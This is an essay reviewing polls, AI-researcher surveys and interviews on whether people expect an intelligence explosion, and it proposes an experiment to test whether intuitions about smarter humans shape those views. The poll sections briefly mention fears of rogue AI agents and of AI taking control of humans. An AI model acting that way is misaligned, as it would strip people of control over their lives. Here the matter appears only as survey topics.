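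## How these intuitions bear on beliefs about an intelligence explosion

Even if people find it hard to imagine much smarter humans, that affects their view of AI only if they think about machines in the same way. The popular claim assumes that they do. Its reasoning seems to be:

1. Someone can't picture a human who is much smarter than any living person.
2. She therefore can't picture a machine that is much smarter than any living person.
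3. She doesn't expect things she can't picture.
4. She therefore dismisses an intelligence explosion.

It is doubtful that people's intuitions about enhancing humans carry over to machines, because people have other ways of thinking about machines. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and nobody had to imagine a cleverer human to accept this. It is also doubtful that people reject whatever they can't picture. Hardly anyone can picture four billion years, but most people who have learned that the Earth is older than that believe it.

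If the reasoning were right, one would expect the following:

- Most people doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than humans.
- Those who do expect it think machines will be only slightly ahead.
- Few people worry about superintelligence.
- Specialists, who have had practice in thinking about greater minds, mostly accept the argument for an intelligence explosion.
- People who find it easy to imagine smarter humans are more likely to expect an intelligence explosion.

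### Whether people expect smarter machines

In April 2024, YouGov asked 1,113 American citizens when, if ever, they expected computers to become more intelligent than people. The table gives the results from *Emerging Technology* (2024).

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Computers are already more intelligent | 30% |
| Before 2050 | 18% |
| 2050–2099 | 11% |
| 2100 or later | 7% |
| Never | 15% |
| Not sure | 20% |

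Two-thirds thought that computers were already more intelligent than people or would be one day, and about one in seven said this would never happen. The share who think computers are already more intelligent has doubled since 2022, according to a headline in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026).

Some of the 30% may have been thinking of how much a computer can store or how fast it can calculate. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, a survey of 1,110 citizens in July 2026, separated different kinds of thinking and compared AI with different people.

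| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson | 23% | 27% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

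AI's lead was 45 points over the average toddler and 27 over the average high school student, but only one point over the professor. These answers resemble the left-hand part of Yudkowsky's line of minds, with AI close to the professor. Respondents were also willing to rank a machine above themselves. When they compared AI's thinking with their own, more said AI was better than said it was worse.

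People are less impressed by AI when they consider particular tasks. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Fewer of them now say it is worse at driving or at giving medical and financial advice, but most of those who changed their minds now rate it "about the same" rather than "better". The share who think AI is better rose for only one task, helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

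We would expect this pattern if people could imagine AI catching up with humans but had trouble imagining it going further. But a simpler explanation for these tasks is that people who have never let an AI drive their car or manage their savings have little reason to call it better than a human, whatever they can imagine.

### How far ahead, and how soon

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and asked when they expected each to arrive. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

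The typical respondent therefore seems to have expected AI to go from expert to superhuman in about three years. Someone who expected such a fast rise would hardly be underrating an intelligence explosion. But the institute did not ask about the interval itself, and many respondents had probably not thought about either date before.

Other polls imply a slower rise. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI*, report that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s and that they expected it to be significantly more intelligent by the end of the 2040s. In the British counterpart, Public First's *What does the public think about AI*, 47% thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and 39% expected it to be ten times more intelligent by the end of the 2040s.

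Intelligence has no unit for measuring one mind as ten times as intelligent as another, so the 39% can't have meant an exact amount. But they were willing to say that a machine could be far more intelligent than a person. They do not seem to have considered Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

The best support for the popular claim comes from Dupont and colleagues' question about which past technology came closest to AI in importance. Americans tended to choose the computer or the internet, and did not rate AI as highly as electricity or the printing press. Yet many of the same people presumably expected AI to overtake human intelligence within 25 years. If it did, it could do the work of scientists and engineers as well as help them communicate, so the internet seems far too modest a comparison. Apparently, these respondents could imagine a smarter machine but had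 not thought through what it would do.

Expectations have risen moderately since then. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 53% of registered voters in early 2026 thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Dupont and colleagues also found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Exponential-growth bias would produce this kind of surprise, but so would a few unexpected inventions.

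### Fear of AI

Most Americans are worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Fox News poll, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

People in other countries have similar fears. In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this was almost certain.

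Few people in 2026 seem to find the danger from AI "kind of cool", the reaction Sam Harris expected from his audience. But a person can answer "somewhat concerned" in a survey without feeling much alarm or thinking about the subject again. Quinnipiac also ran its poll soon after warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the concern may have come from the news.

These figures don't show that people expect an intelligence explosion. Someone can be terrified of criminals who use AI to design a virus and still think that AI will never improve itself, while an engineer might expect very rapid self-improvement and look forward to it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but even more worry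 that people will use it to harm others. Much of the fear is therefore about what people would do with AI, and people can have that fear without believing that AI will become smarter than humans.

Most of the results on superintelligence itself are about whether people want it. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Forty-five percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

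Teslo thinks people sense that such a world would gradually take away their control over their own lives. If she is right, they have understood something important about superintelligence, and rejecting that world doesn't show a failure of imagination any more than refusing a brain chip does. But we can't tell from the poll how clearly they pictured the world they were rejecting. A person could object to being governed by a machine regardless of how intelligent it was, just as she might object to being governed by a foreign king.

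The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many people who object to building superhuman AI now still expect it soon, though others might persuade themselves that an outcome they dislike won't happen. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and 49% expected it within five years, so at least 13% must have held both views.

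People who know more about AI seem to worry more about it. In the same poll, people who scored high on AI knowledge were more likely than others to consider the risks good reasons not to develop advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Understanding AI may make people see dangers that others miss, or worried people may read more about AI.

### Polls about self-improvement

Polls that ask the public directly about AI self-improvement are hard to find. The closest substitute is a question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* about how AI will compare with professionals in ten years. Forty-four percent of Americans thought AI would be better at creating software, 20% about equal, and 19% worse.

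AI systems are largely software, so the 44% had accepted something close to a premise of Good's argument. They would still have had to notice that an AI could write the software for a better AI. Someone could give the same answer while thinking only that programmers would lose their jobs.

Many people may also not know that leading AI companies aim to create superintelligence. Dupont and colleagues found that 44% of Americans were unaware of this, as were 40% of Public First's British respondents. Fewer than a quarter in either country thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea.

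A better poll question would be, "Suppose AI became as good as people at designing AI. Would progress in AI then slow down, continue at the same speed or get faster?" People who said it would get faster could then say by how much. This would separate an expectation of self-improvement from fear of AI and from views about when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers have asked specialists similar questions, but apparently not the public.

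### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey took place in autumn 2023, so it shows what specialists thought before most of the recent progress. It followed similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

About 300 respondents read a short argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

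Others estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the median answers, where "full automation" means the arrival of such machines.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of full automation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
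| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical researcher thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, and that a sudden explosion was possible but unlikely. The public apparently expected superhuman AI three years after expert-level AI, a much bolder forecast, although the two surveys used different definitions.

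These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though AI improved a lot. Researchers did come to expect human-level AI earlier. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2060, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, by 2047. New examples of capable AI seem to have persuaded them that human-level AI would come sooner, but not that it would improve itself faster once it arrived.

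This is a problem for the view that people underrate an intelligence explosion because they lack examples. ChatGPT was an example of what AI can do, but not of AI doing AI research. Seeing it write poems gave people who doubted that self-improvement would keep going no reason to change their minds.

Another of the researchers' answers may explain their caution. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. The researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If that is right, adding millions of artificial researchers would speed up progress less than one might expect unless they also had much more computing power.

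Specialists' forecasts are not very reliable either. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers gave full automation even odds by 2047 when asked about "tasks", but by 2116 when asked about "occupations". The researchers also thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge proved about three years after the forecast.

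Fifty-five percent of the researchers thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Why researchers disagree

In August and September 2025, Field interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improvement or attended related workshops, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part.

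Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth:

- **Computing power.** Eleven interviewees mentioned it as a possible limit. Some thought engineers could overcome it, while others saw physical barriers.
- **Data.** Five thought a lack of good data might hold AI back. One said that data determines how far self-improvement can go.
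- **Judging its own work.** One researcher thought self-improvement could begin only once a model could evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had been unable to do until fairly recently.
- **Research taste.** Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas for research and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

A PhD student argued that research taste would be especially difficult for AI because even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell in advance which ideas will transform a field. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the best ideas are exceptional. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later is some evidence against this view, since it apparently contained new ideas. But Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify that one, whereas no similar program can confirm that a new way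 of training AI will work. Someone has to try it, which may take a great deal of computing power.

Another sceptic, who worked at a leading AI company, objected to the idea that self-improvement would start suddenly one day. He thought it was already happening and would continue gradually.

These doubts are all about whether the loop would keep going and how fast it would run, and so correspond to doubts about the size of r, the ratio of each gain to the one before. None of them depends on being unable to picture a greater mind. One researcher at an AI company who did expect very rapid self-improvement said he couldn't picture the result, and compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which nobody can see. Vinge said much the same about his "opaque wall". People can evidently believe in an intelligence explosion without being able to imagine what would come after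 it, and they can also understand the argument and doubt its conclusion.

Researchers at AI companies were more likely to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One interviewee attributed this to direct experience, saying that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. This fits the view that examples change minds, since these researchers had seen a relevant example in their own use of AI for research.

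But there are other explanations. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said that when he wrote about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, other users didn't think it was possible. If people's opinions depend this much on those around them, then intuitions about enhanced humans may have little influence.

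### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

Direct measurements of AI can replace some of the reasoning from apes and memory pills. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues followed a measure of how long a task AI can complete, produced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2025 AI could handle software tasks of about one or two hours. One researcher at an AI company assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months, as it roughly had since 2024. He thought AI might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take 20 months at that rate.

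Steady doubling is exponential growth, but it doesn't show how much of the progress comes from AI helping with research. An interviewee from a nonprofit organisation thought the most useful step would be to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers at the leading companies. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. Teslo cites this assessment when she writes that AI companies are racing towards AI that improves itself.

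A single measurement of a speed-up can't show whether the next gain will be larger or smaller. Evaluators would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models to find out.

The public may not see much of this evidence. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for their own use, and only four expected them to release such models to the public. If companies keep these models to themselves, people outside would have to rely on reports by evaluators or on their own intuitions.

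### Testing the link

None of these surveys shows whether people who struggle to imagine smarter humans also doubt an intelligence explosion. YouGov's 2024 survey came closest, because it asked the same people about brain implants, gene editing and computers more intelligent than humans. Among those who had heard of brain implants, 38% thought their widespread use would be good for society and 29% thought it would be bad. YouGov's tables break down the answers by characteristics such as age, income and party, but a researcher with the individual answers could check whether people who welcomed implants were also more likely to expect computers to overtake humans.

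Even a strong correlation would leave the cause unclear. Science-fiction fans, for example, might like the idea of brain implants and also expect superintelligence, without one causing the other. YouGov also asked whether people thought these technologies would be good or bad, which measures acceptance, whereas the popular claim depends on how well people understand them.

An experiment could do better by randomly assigning people to read one of three stories of equal length. In one, a biochemist takes a drug that makes her smarter, uses her improved mind to invent a stronger drug, and then does the same again. In another, an athlete takes a series of drugs that make him stronger, each invented by somebody else. The third story would have nothing to do with enhancement, and none of the three would mention AI.

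After an unrelated task, all participants would answer the same questions about AI, such as whether progress would speed up once AI could design AI, and how long it would take to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it. To measure how well participants grasped cognitive self-enhancement, the researchers would then ask what the biochemist might do next if she took a new drug that made her smarter. They would measure acceptance separately, by asking whether participants would take such a drug themselves.

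If intuitions about humans carry over to machines, people who read about the biochemist should expect faster self-improvement in AI than people who read about the athlete. If they learned from her story how self-enhancement works but did not change their views on AI, the assumption that these intuitions carry over would be wrong.

Nobody knows how fast AI would improve itself, so the experiment would also need a problem with a known answer to show whether people underestimate growth. The researchers could tell participants that a machine's first improvement is worth 10 points and that each later one is 20% larger than the last, then ask for the total after ten rounds. Some participants could get the same problem about a biochemist's intelligence or an athlete's strength, which would show whether people reason worse about increases in intelligence than about increases in strength. With about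 1,600 people in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who expected AI progress to speed up.
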